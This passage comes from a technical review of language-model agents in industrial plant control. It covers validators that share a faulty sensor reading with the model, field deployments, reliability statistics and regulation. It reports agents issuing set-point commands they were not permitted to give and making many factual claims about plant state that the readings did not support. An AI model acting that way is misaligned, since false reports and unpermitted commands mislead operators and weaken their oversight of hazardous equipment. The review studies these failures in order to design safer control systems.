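Vyas and Mercangöz report a small test with and without the graph on six scenarios in which GPT-5 nano had failed. Between zero and four of 12 runs with the graph avoided a stop, depending on what else was in the prompt, compared with none of eight without it. The groups were not matched, and even the best result could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). In several runs, the models proposed drawing more liquid from a drum that was already draining, although the prompt contained the relevant levels and control loops.

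The validators were also better than they would be in a real plant. In the reactor environment that accompanies the tutorial, the same program serves as both the plant and the digital twin. The twin in *OperAItor* starts from an exact copy of the plant, including the active faults, even if the agent's diagnosis is wrong. A real plant's twin would have to rely on the diagnosis. If it used only the top-ranked fault, then in six of the 20 scenarios it would have started from a fault that wasn't present. The experiments therefore measure how well the loop can work with a perfect simulation.

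### When the model and the validator share a false reading

The loop's formulas use the plant state x in both the prompt and the validator. A simulation can supply the true state, but in a working plant x is an estimate from sensors, so the validator checks whether the action would be safe if that estimate were correct.

Suppose a tank holds 1,000 litres. The last level reading was 700 litres, but an operator has since filled the tank to 950. The model proposes adding 200 litres. The trial run starts at 700 and ends at 900, so the validator accepts the proposal, and the real tank overflows by 150 litres. A longer trial run from the same reading would give the same result. A second language model would probably approve the proposal if its prompt contained the same reading. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) also warns that a reviewer based on the same model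 as the designer isn't truly independent.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of decisions in which false data make an unsafe action look safe, so that the model proposes it and the validator accepts it. In the remaining decisions, the model proposes an unsafe action with probability p, and the validator misses it with probability m:

P(unsafe action approved) = s + (1 − s) · p · m

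With invented values of 5% for p and 2% for m, the risk is 0.1% if the data are always right. If s is 1%, the risk rises to 1.1%. Even a perfect model and a perfect simulation would reduce it only to 1%, so better measurements would help more than a better model.

One fault in *OperAItor* could test how well a digital twin checks an agent's proposals when both rely on the same faulty sensor. A pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, so the controller, which aims for 3.0 bar, closes the hydrogen vent and pushes the true pressure towards 4.2 bar. At 4.2 bar the sensor would show 3.0 bar, and an agent and a twin that relied on it would treat the pressure as normal. The first high-pressure interlock receives the true pressure, so it acts at 4.0 bar. The twin also receives the true state, so the published results don't include this shared error. Researchers could start the twin from the faulty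 reading and count how many bad proposals it accepts.

Other measurements can reveal such a fault. In a separate test by Vyas and Mercangöz, statistical monitoring confirmed the pressure error within a minute, mainly because the usual relationship between the measurements had broken down. For the tank, software can compare the change in volume with the flow in and out:

r = (V₂ − V₁) − ∫ (q_in − q_out) dt

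V₁ and V₂ are the volumes according to the level sensor, and the flow rates q come from separate meters. If the meters show a net inflow of 2 litres a second for a minute but the level reading doesn't change, r is −120 litres. The validator should then withhold approval until someone resolves the conflict. This test can't detect liquid that an operator adds through an unmetered hose, but a separate high-level switch can, provided its signal doesn't pass through the same frozen data server as the level reading.

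The evidence rules of Misra and colleagues can make it compulsory to check a reading against other sensors. *OperAItor* requires an action to cite readings from a trusted record that the model can't alter. But software fills that record from the plant's measurements, so a citation proves that the reading exists, not that it is accurate. To make the check compulsory, the record must also include the result of the comparison with other sensors.

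Plant knowledge K can cause the same problem, because it also appears in both the prompt and the validator. If engineers forgot an interlock when they built the graph, the model won't receive it and a symbolic check based on that graph won't enforce it. Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, proposes validating a model's actions against piping and instrumentation diagrams. This check is independent only if engineers built the graph from sources other than those diagrams.

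### Using the language model only before control begins

The language model can also do all its work before the controller starts. *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) proposes LCAE, a method in which the language model reads the plant's documents once and a small numerical controller then runs the process without calling it.

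The model turns the documents into "relation cards". Each card names an action, a measurement it affects, the direction of the effect and the delay. One card might record that opening the cooling valve lowers the reactor temperature after two to five minutes. The design calls for checks that every card refers to known variables and is supported by the documents. An embedding model then converts the cards into lists of numbers, which stay fixed.

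The controller learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives a numerical reward. It also compares recent actions with the measurements that followed and calculates a gain g between 0 and 2 for each card. A gain of 1 is neutral and applies when there is no recent evidence. During training, the part of the program that estimates the value of an action a receives it in this form:

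f(a) = tanh( g ⊙ M·a )ᵀ V

M links each action to its cards, V contains the cards' numbers, and ⊙ multiplies each entry by its gain. The tanh function limits the influence of very large actions. If opening the cooling valve has recently had little effect, the controller can learn to give that card a gain below 1.

LCAE gets its plant knowledge from documents and its plant state from recent measurements. Each decision needs only a short calculation, so the controller doesn't wait several seconds for an answer. Engineers can also inspect and correct the cards beforehand. But the controller can't interpret a new shift note or the description of an unfamiliar fault.

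LCAE remains vulnerable to bad data. Zong and colleagues advise withholding cards based on outdated documents until somebody rechecks them. A faulty sensor can distort the gains and the controller's decisions, and LCAE doesn't correct measurements or block unsafe actions. It therefore needs the same interlocks and independent sensors as an agent that calls a language model.

Zong and colleagues present no experimental results, but they specify what would count against their idea. The cards would be useless if a controller without them learned just as well from the same amount of training, or if shuffling the links between actions and effects made no difference.

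## Reports from working plants

Language models already have access to data from working plants, but most answer questions rather than issue commands. The best-documented installation is at two gas power plants, where engineers from GE Vernova, a maker of gas turbines and their controllers, set up an assistant for investigating alarms and shutdowns. Their November 2026 paper, *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, also describes two designs they abandoned, which is unusual.

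### Tracing a shutdown at two gas power plants

When a controller detects a dangerous condition, it automatically shuts down, or "trips", the turbine, and an engineer then has to find the cause. The controller's program consists of function blocks (small operators such as logic gates, timers and comparators) connected by named signals. The engineer traces backwards from the trip signal block by block, which can take hours. The plants forbid sending data to the internet, so the assistant and its language model run on a single server at the site.

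The knowledge graph has a node for every block and every signal. Edges lead from each signal to the blocks that read it, and from each block to the signals it writes. At one plant, the graph covers seven controllers and has 221,406 nodes and 402,240 edges. A laptop can build it in under 30 seconds. Each version of the graph corresponds to one export from the engineering tool and never mixes old and new records.

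Every question must fit one of eight query types. An engineer can look up a block or a signal, ask which blocks produce or use a signal, trace causes upstream or effects downstream, find a path between two items, or retrieve the part of the graph around an item. Text rules recognise common phrasings such as "what drives", and the language model classifies the other questions. If no type fits, the software returns no answer rather than running the nearest match.

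Ambiguous names are common. On one turbine controller, the block name RUNG_1 occurs in more than 150 places. When a name has several matches, the software lists them and asks the engineer to choose. When it has none, the query stops with a "not found" message, so nobody can mistake a typing error for a signal without causes. Traces have fixed limits of 10 steps and 150 nodes. If a limit cuts a result short, the software records this with the evidence, so this kind of incomplete retrieval is visible.

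The assistant can read the plant's alarm server and data archive but can't write to the control system.

### Two abandoned designs

The team first tried to build the graph from a 6,979-page PDF, the format in which engineers usually exchange the control logic. Qwen 3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model that can read images, extracted the blocks and connections from each page. 97% of the blocks it listed were real, but only 51% of the connections matched the controller. If the errors were independent, a trace across five of these connections would be entirely correct about 3% of the time (0.51⁵).

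The model copied 75% of the logic equations exactly on a sample of 100 pages but only 36% over the whole document, so a small trial could have hidden the problem. The document was also unsuitable because about 65% of its pages contained no diagrams, printed labels often differed from the controller's internal names, and reading one page at a time lost the connections between pages. The team asked controls engineers for a better source and learned that the engineering tool could export the same structure as a table. Software reads one controller's table in under ten seconds, whereas the model had needed 3.1 hours on four data-centre graphics processors.

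In the other abandoned design, an agent planned its own queries on the correct graph. The team compared this design with the fixed queries on 40 questions, running each three times and using the same language model to write the answers.

| Measure | Agent plans its queries | Fixed queries |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness, scored by a language model | 85% | 94% |
| Median response time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
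| Response time exceeded by the slowest 5% | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
| Average tokens per question | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Average database calls | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Overlap of retrieved items between runs | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The overlap is the number of items that two runs have in common, divided by the number that either run retrieved:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two runs that each retrieve 20 items and have 15 in common would score 0.6, which is the 15 shared items divided by the 25 distinct items retrieved across both runs. The agent made between 0 and 31 database calls per question, so it sometimes answered without retrieving anything. An engineer who asked the same question twice could therefore get answers based on different evidence, or on none.

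The correctness scores are weaker evidence than the other rows. Software generated the questions from templates based on the supported operations, so every question had a suitable fixed query. An agent could still be better for questions that no fixed query covers, which the deployed system refuses. All the test questions concerned the surroundings of one alarm. A language model wrote the reference answers and another model call scored the responses, but the differences in speed and overlap don't depend on that scoring. The team uses the scores to compare designs during development, not to estimate accuracy in the field.

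### The compressor valve trip

In October 2025, a turbine at a unit that now has the assistant tripped because of a compressor bleed valve, which releases air from the compressor. The team later replayed the case. A query upstream from the trip signal led to a block with this logic:

trip = (A OR D) AND (NOT B) AND C

A becomes true when the valve's measured position differs too much from its commanded position. B and C describe the turbine's operating condition. D is a latch that uses the block's own output to keep the trip signal on once it has started. Since the latch can't start a trip by itself, A must have come first.

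A separate program then checked the archived readings. The controller had lowered the valve command from 100 to 40 to close the valve partway, but the measured position had stayed near 97.

This diagnosis needed both plant knowledge and plant state. The graph contains the conditions that can cause a trip, including the rule that such a mismatch shuts down a turbine, and the archive shows that the mismatch, between 40 and 97, occurred. The graph must also match the logic in use when the readings were recorded. If engineers had changed that logic after October 2025, the replay would have needed the older version of the graph. Stale data is not a problem when investigating a past event, because the readings only have to be right for the moment of the trip.

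The GE Vernova paper concludes that the valve did not move. The quoted readings don't quite establish this, because a position sensor stuck at 97 would give the same readings. The controller would have tripped the turbine in either case, but a technician would have to repair a different part.

The published answer also shows why the team guarantees only the retrieved graph and not the model's wording. It lists 34 signals further upstream and describes some of them, including TNK14HS2_SEL, as tank level and pressure indicators. But it also describes the signal L14HS as a high-speed condition, and the shared code "14HS" suggests that TNK14HS2_SEL is a speed threshold unrelated to any tank.

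### Fault diagnosis at Daikin

In April 2025, Hitachi and Daikin began testing an AI agent at a factory in Sakai, Japan, that makes commercial air conditioners. A technician who finds a faulty pump or valve describes the failure on a tablet, and the agent suggests causes and repairs. Hitachi researchers Yoshimura and Nonaka (2026) report in their slide presentation *Industrial AI Agents Beyond RAG* that the agent uses GPT-4o with work records, a knowledge graph made from the plant's drawings, and instructions for a standard method of accident analysis.

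An early version that used only document retrieval could handle known failures. When a failure was similar to a recorded one, the system detected that something was clogged but not where, and it got the cause of a new failure wrong. Well-run factories often have failures that don't match a recorded one because, as Yoshimura points out in *‘Sensing’ plant floor disruption*, engineers add countermeasures after each incident, so serious failures seldom repeat.

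In one example, a weighing cylinder received 530 grams of refrigerant instead of 500. Given only the work records, GPT-4o suggested a valve failure without saying which valve. Given the drawings and the analysis method as well, it listed solenoid valves SV-5A and SV-5B, or an internal leak in valve ATV-303, as possible causes. The second answer is much more useful to a technician, though Yoshimura and Nonaka don't say which valve was faulty.

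Overall, the system's output included 90% of the experts' answers, compared with 67% for the version with retrieval alone. This measure is recall, which doesn't fall when the output also contains wrong causes. Hitachi (2025) calls a similar figure "accuracy" and explains in a footnote that it comes from five failure situations for five types of equipment, which two experienced technicians rated on a five-point scale. That test took place before the trial, but Yoshimura's later article attributes nearly the same figures to the trial itself. The article also has the agent "take corrective action", although Hitachi's announcement describes only advice to a technician.

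Hitachi tested Naivy, an assistant that combines worksite events with a virtual model of the site, at a plant of the chipmaker Renesas. Hitachi (2025) reports that inexperienced workers performed about 30% better in facility management tasks. This is one of the few field results that measure people's work rather than the model's answers.

### Assistants and AI control in control rooms

GridCompanion, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, helps operators of electricity distribution grids. Fraunhofer IOSB's *Agentic Industrial AI* (2026) describes how a locally hosted language model receives current measurements, switching states and the grid's layout, then selects conventional programs to calculate power flows or the effects of a further failure. Operators can inspect every tool call and intermediate result. The model can't switch anything or change a set point. The institute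 is running the first practical tests in its control-room laboratory and has not yet published results.

The same institute connected an assistant to a small test plant with tanks, a pump and a valve, where it can read sensors and carry out simple control tasks. The assistant has read-only access to an injection-moulding machine.

Honeywell (2026) describes a live proof of concept of Experion Cognition, software that makes both recommendations and automated decisions, at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Honeywell doesn't state whether the software's agents use a language model. In several pilots, the software made predictions on average 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. That could give operators valuable time, but the figure is hard to interpret without the number of missed alarms and false predictions. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered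 Autonomous Operations* mentions up to 20% greater efficiency and 20% less downtime as potential gains, not measured ones.

Other industrial AI, often not a language model, already runs in closed loop, meaning its outputs change the process without a person approving each one. ManufacturingTomorrow (2026) describes the main model of the Chinese automation company SUPCON as built for sensor time series, unlike standard language models. AIChE's *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations* reports that a reinforcement-learning controller from Yokogawa ran a distillation column for nearly a year at a chemical plant of the Japanese company ENEOS Materials. According to PROCESS Worldwide, the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. These examples show that companies will let AI control their plants, but not whether a language model would do it well.

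### Language models that act on real equipment

At the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that produces X-rays for dozens of experiments at once, a language-model agent can move parts of the machine. A mistake can interrupt the beam, losing at least 30 minutes and sometimes hours. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a user asked the agent to measure how the beam's height changes when certain magnets open and close.

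The agent first found the right signals among more than 230,000, using a curated database of about 10,000 important ones. It retrieved each magnet's smallest and largest gap over the previous three days, then wrote a script to move the magnet between those values in 30 steps and back. After each step, the script waited five seconds for the magnet to settle and measured the beam five times. An operator must approve every script that writes to the control system.

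This design has two features that would also suit a factory. The archived data kept the movements within a range that the machine had recently used. Ordinary code ran the measurements, which took about an hour, so the model's response time didn't matter once the magnets were moving. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours. Hellert and colleagues state that the agent upheld all safety constraints, but they don't report how many scripts were rejected or how many signals were wrongly identified.

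In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on experience with agents at another X-ray source, near Chicago. They advise developers to build physical limits into the tools and never rely on the agent to enforce them. The tools should also reject commands to equipment that is already busy, because a model can make several calls at once. An agent's statement that it has finished a task shouldn't replace the record of what the equipment did.

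In an experiment, the Korea Institute of Energy Research let agents change set points on a real air-handling plant without approval of each command. The plant uses commercial equipment to supply very dry air to a test chamber. *Narrow and Deep* reports that software checked each command against a list of permitted set points, an allowed range and limits on the rate of change. The software also checked whether a person had recently changed something.

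The controlled variable reached its target band in 12 of 14 runs. All eight attempts to raise the air's dew point succeeded within 15 to 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of six attempts to raise the chamber temperature succeeded in about an hour. The tasks were fairly easy, since changing the humidity set point once was enough in at least one run. The study did not compare these results with those of a conventional program.

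In 15 of the 25 commands the software refused, the agent had chosen a set point that the run didn't allow, usually the chilled-water temperature. The researchers hadn't told the agent which set point it could use, and the plant's documentation recommends adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air. The refusals show that accurate plant knowledge can lead an agent to commands it has no permission to give, and don't necessarily indicate poor engineering judgement.

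The agents controlled the plant more reliably than they reported on it. With GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in the readings and tool results of that turn. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant at every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. In two GLM-5.2 runs, software put current readings into every prompt (state injection) and asked the model again if it answered without calling a tool. In those runs, 31–38% of claims were unsupported, compared with 47–59% in similar runs. This is rare evidence from real equipment in favour of state injection, but the runs were few and shorter, and the researchers made both changes together.

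### How the Korean agents used plant knowledge

The Korean researchers also tested four open-weight models on nine tasks replayed from the plant's records. Each task had a plausible misjudgement to avoid, such as blaming a fault for a stop that the automatic control had caused. The models avoided the main misjudgement in about 6% of trials when they received only controller addresses and raw numbers. They avoided it in 60.5% with names and units, and in 80.2% with a text describing the plant's sensors, connections and past lessons. The gain from the text came mainly from three tasks whose answers it contained. On two diagnosis tasks that it didn't cover, the rate rose by 13 percentage points on one and fell by 3 on the other.

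The way the models received this knowledge made a large difference, as their average scores on the tasks show.

| Form of the plant knowledge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Names and units only | 0.566 |
| With descriptive text in the prompt | 0.777 |
| With the same text, sentences shuffled | 0.685 |
| With the whole ontology in the prompt as JSON | 0.717 |
| With the ontology behind query tools | 0.638 |
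| With plant documents behind a search tool | 0.597 |

The documents contained more information than the text in the prompt, but the models called the search tool in only 21 of 108 trials. They used lessons from past incidents when these were in the prompt but seldom searched the operating journal for them. The smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, scored higher with the text (0.737) than the largest did without it (0.672). For a plant that must run its model on site, a well-written description of the equipment may help more than a larger model. The description must fit in the prompt, however. This one had about 45,000 characters, while the plant's journal and documents already had about 1.5 million.

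### What the field results can and can't establish

| Installation | Does the model advise or act? | Live data | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, two gas power plants | Advises | Alarms and archived readings | Comparison of designs, one replayed trip |
| Hitachi at Daikin, Sakai | Advises | None described; a technician reports the fault | Ratings by two technicians |
| Hitachi at Renesas | Advises | Events and conditions at the worksite | About 30% better work by inexperienced staff |
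| Fraunhofer GridCompanion | Advises | Grid measurements and switching states | None yet |
| Fraunhofer tank test plant | Can act | Sensor readings | None yet |
| Honeywell at Borouge, Ruwais | Advises and acts, but the type of model is unstated | Not specified | Average warning time before alarms |
| Advanced Light Source | Acts after approval | Archived and current readings | Preparation time for one experiment |
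| Korean air-handling plant | Acts within fixed limits | Current readings | Targets reached, refused commands, false reports |

The table excludes the factory experiment by Köhle and colleagues at Siemens because it was simulated. Field reports can reveal problems that a simulation's designers wouldn't have included, such as a 6,979-page document that was the wrong source. They can also show that an assistant works on a real plant's computers and under its access rules.

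These reports are much weaker evidence of how often such systems succeed. Companies choose which trials to announce, and a plant that drops an assistant has little reason to say so. The reports also usually lack a comparison with similar plants that didn't use one. At the gas power plants, site policies prevent the export of usage data, so GE Vernova can't report whether engineers find causes faster or the turbines run for longer. The plants could record the time from each trip to a confirmed cause and release only the averages.

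When an operator approves each action, a clean safety record depends on both the operator and the model. The number of proposals that operators rejected, and their reasons, would show how much of the safety came from the model.

Published safety results from a language model in closed-loop control of a production plant are hard to find, and none of the commercial installations in the table has any. The closest are from the 14 Korean runs, in which set points changed only through the safety software and the original setting was restored at the end of every run. But even if none of these runs did harm, the true rate of harmful runs could be as high as 19%, with 95% confidence.

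If n independent cases pass without an unsafe action, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n, so about 300 cases are needed to show a rate below 1%. An agent that makes a decision every ten minutes reaches 300 in about two days, but most of those decisions would come during quiet operation, when almost any controller is safe. A plant with one serious fault a month would take 25 years to record 300 faults. Companies would have to combine records from many sites, which confidentiality rules at plants like those of GE Vernova's customers currently make difficult.

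## What reviews, safety standards and official guidance ask for

Few of the agents in research papers have run on real equipment. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, a 2026 review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, found that four of 66 studies did so. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, placed eight of 88 publications in their highest readiness band.

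### How the reviews counted

| | Heating and cooling | Industrial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | One index of peer-reviewed work | Four databases, including preprints |
| Period | January 2023 to March 2026 | 2020 to September 2025 |
| Records found | 142 | 2,341 |
| Studies included | 66 | 88 |
| Selection and coding | Screening by title and abstract, then full text; one reviewer coded the studies | A language model scored titles and abstracts; the researchers judged the full texts |
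| Closest to real use | 4 pilot studies, none in sustained operation | 8 publications at readiness levels 7 to 9 |

The four heating and cooling studies cover three deployments, because two papers describe the same trial in a real office. In that trial, a model received heat maps of the room, comments from occupants and sensor readings, and chose the temperature settings. The reported energy saving was 47.9% over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. The review rates this work "near-term", meaning feasible but in need of more field validation or integration. Only one other study got that rating. The review rates the remaining 63 "research-only" and none as ready for use now, which would require sustained or repeated operation under human oversight.

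Control is the weakest area. Twelve of the 15 studies on it used only simulation. A paper on a hospital's chillers is presented as a field study, but its methods section describes a simulation calibrated to the plant.

The eight publications in the other survey call for similar caution, because levels 7 to 9 of the readiness scale run from a system prototype to routine operation, and some of the eight may describe trials. The survey also covers power grids, computer networks and logistics, and only 19 of its 88 publications concern production and manufacturing. Assisting users was a purpose of 71 systems, and control was a purpose of 23.

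A much smaller review, *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), found the same pattern in manufacturing. Eight of its nine studies were at the lowest readiness level, and the exception used tabletop robots.

These figures count publications rather than plants. The heating and cooling review left out preprints and company documents, which might report newer systems or failed ones. Both main searches ended before GE Vernova published its paper on the power-plant assistant.

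### The failures they report

Henkel and colleagues collected 308 mentions of limitations. The most common, with 44 mentions, was doubt about whether results would carry over to other sites or to real conditions. Hallucination and unstable output had 33 mentions, poor or scarce data also had 33, and computing demands and delay had 29. Because these counts depend on what researchers chose to mention, they don't measure how much harm each problem does.

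Only 11 of the 88 publications (12.5%) gave evidence that the agent updated its internal model when the system around it changed, compared with about 22% in an earlier survey of conventional industrial agents. The count includes only what the papers documented, so readers can't tell whether the other 77 systems worked from stale data.

The heating and cooling review focuses on errors that a good score can hide. In one study, additional training raised a model's accuracy at naming faults from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but its explanations of the causes could still be wrong. The model also needed separate training for other types of equipment. Other models wrote code that ran but used the wrong sensor relationship, or building simulations that ran with the wrong schedules. Some produced persuasive but false reasons for a control decision. The review also identifies practical problems with slow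 responses and dependence on commercial models that providers can change without notice.

It therefore recommends repeating tests across prompts and model versions, and checking outputs against engineering knowledge. Ren and colleagues similarly want to judge agents on whole tasks, including how stable the agents are and how they handle exceptions. But they don't explain how they selected the literature, so their overview can't support a count of successes.

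### How functional safety measures reliability

Engineers who design safety systems use a more specific measure than task success. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, applies to safety functions, such as closing a tank's inlet valve when the level gets too high. It grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The two lowest levels allow these failure rates:

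| Level | Needed at most once a year: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |

Each higher SIL is ten times stricter. The failure probability covers the whole chain from sensor to valve. If the level sensor has a 0.5% chance of failing when needed, the logic 0.1% and the valve 2%, the total is about 2.6%, which falls within SIL 1 even though the logic is much more reliable than that.

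Besides a numerical target for failures, IEC 61508 sets requirements for how engineers specify, develop, test and modify a safety function. The target isn't enough because, while engineers can estimate the rate at which hardware wears out, a software mistake is present from the start and appears whenever the right conditions occur.

### What failure-free runs can prove

Suppose that an agent fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

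p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473.

GPT-4.1-mini recovered the simulated mixing module in all 50 fault runs, which gives a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit of 5.8% on its failure rate. That limit falls within the SIL 1 range for probability of failure on demand (1% to 10%), but the result does not make the agent a SIL 1 system.

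The researchers repeated five faults ten times each, so the 50 runs were not independent. If the agent gets the same result every time on a given fault, the repetitions add no information. The test then amounts to five runs, and the upper limit rises to 45%. The right limit probably lies between that and the limit for 50 independent runs, since a language model's answers vary.

The mix of faults in a test may also differ from the plant's. GPT-4o-mini's 82% success rate was an average over five equally common faults, and its rate for a degraded pump was 50%. If degraded pumps made up 80% of a plant's faults and the other four types 5% each, its overall success rate would be 58%.

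Even a representative simulation would not measure a safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL counts only dangerous failures, including those caused by broken sensors, wiring and valves, which a simulation may leave out. An agent may leave the plant safe without restoring production, or may cross a pressure limit while restoring it.

The hourly column of the SIL table also applies to an agent that makes decisions all day. If the agent runs for T hours with no failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/T per hour. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years on one plant.

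Changing the model undermines the count, because the earlier runs tested a different system. Vyas and colleagues recommend fixing the model version, recording it with every decision and replaying a set of known faults before each update. The replay can catch new errors on those faults, but it provides little evidence about how the model handles others.

### What official guidance says about language models and data

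In voluntary guidance from December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because they can produce plausible but false information. The agencies describe language models as typically working at the business levels, possibly on data exported from the plant. A language-model supervisor that chooses pumps or set points goes well beyond that use.

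The agencies advise keeping a person involved when AI influences control, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Plants should decide in advance when poor performance will trigger a return to conventional automation or manual operation. Testing should move from simple simulations to realistic equipment outside production, and only then to the plant. Operators should also practise checking the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, so that they keep the skill of running the plant without it.

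The guidance treats data quality mainly as a training-data problem. Old and proprietary equipment makes consistent sensor data hard to collect, and safety-related edge cases are hard to capture. An agent that reads live values also needs to know each reading's age and status. The OPC UA rules are more useful than the guidance for this.

For network security, the agencies prefer systems in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no permanent connection into the control network. This affects the choice of grounding method. An event log or a snapshot can be pushed out this way. A model that reads values on demand needs a path into the control network, unless it reads a copy kept outside, which makes the data older. An agent that sends commands always needs a path inward, and engineers have to restrict it.

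### Standards and European law

According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, current international AI standards are mostly suited to office computing. An exception is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. An agent controlling equipment protected by ordinary interlocks is an example of the second case.

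That document is a technical report, so it offers guidance, not requirements. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered a project for a follow-up with requirements, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which was still in development in early 2025. BSI, the British standards body, describes the same three uses in the scope of the new series, which also covers how security threats can affect safety.

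The two European Union laws that matter most are the AI Act, which sets rules for high-risk AI systems, and the Machinery Regulation, which covers the safety of machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both in July 2026. The dates below for the AI Act and the machinery acts come from *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

| Date | What starts to apply |
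|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, including safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products that it regulates directly |
| 2 August 2028, at the latest | AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation |

Machinery is listed separately because the amendment largely ended the AI Act's direct application to it. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These requirements include quality management, record keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers may until then use standards written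 for the AI Act to show that a machine complies, but EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the AI Act requires training and test data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires these systems to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would include a faulty level sensor. Neither article specifies a maximum failure rate or a number of test runs.

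Whether an agent counts as a "safety component" depends on its function and on what happens if it fails. A&O Shearman explain that AI used solely for automation, optimisation or quality control doesn't qualify unless its failure would create a risk to health or safety.

### Whether a supervisory agent needs its own safety evidence

Vyas and colleagues would keep the language model outside every safety function. In their propose-and-check loop, the model has no authority to execute actions, and the existing interlocks and safety systems remain in force. If these protections work independently of the model, a bad proposal should interrupt production, not injure anyone. The model's reliability then matters mainly for availability, the share of time the plant can run. A major practical advantage is that nobody has to prove the model almost never makes a mistake.

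The opposing argument is that supervisory choices determine how often the safety system has to act. For a function that acts rarely, the frequency of accidents is approximately

H = D × PFD

where D is the number of demands per year and PFD is the probability that the function fails on demand. Suppose that a tank's high-level shut-off has a PFD of 1% and has to act once every ten years. An overflow should then occur about once in 1,000 years. If an agent's transfers raise the demands to one a year, the figure becomes once in 100 years, although the shut-off is exactly as dependable as before.

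An agent can also create a hazard that no safety function covers. For example, it could send a chemical to a tank containing another that reacts with it. The level, pressure and valve positions may all be normal when the transfer starts, and engineers may have left out an interlock because they assumed no operator would ever choose that route.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that adding AI inevitably creates new failure states, which plants must include in their safety procedures. The heating and cooling review treats unsupervised equipment sequencing as high-risk, and none of its 66 studies used a model for this.

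IEC 61508 partly resolves the disagreement. It allows an ordinary control system to remain outside the safety system, without a safety integrity level. But if the control system's failures can place demands on the safety system, engineers must identify the dangerous ones and support their assumed failure rate with operating experience, reliability analysis or recognised data. The assumed rate can't be below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 11 years. A plant can therefore use an agent of unknown reliability, but it can't assume that the agent will rarely place demands on the safety system.

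Engineers can therefore either strengthen the protection or gather better evidence. In the tank example, they could assume one demand a year and install a shut-off with a PFD of 0.1%, which restores the original figure of one overflow in 1,000 years. Or they could show that the agent causes no more than one demand every ten years. That would take about 30 plant-years without a demand, which ten similar plants could collect in three years if they all used the same version of the agent.

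An agent might also reduce the number of demands on the safety system. In the *OperAItor* scenarios, the plant stopped less often with every tested combination of model and validator than it did without an agent. But every scenario began with a fault, so the results can't show how often an agent would disturb a plant that was running normally. A trial would also have to count safety-system activations during normal operation and compare them with the same plant's record under its usual control.

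An assistant with read-only access cannot control the equipment directly, but an operator may still act on a false answer. The agencies list unsafe operating conditions as one possible result. The relevant evidence for such an assistant is therefore how often operators catch a wrong recommendation before following it.
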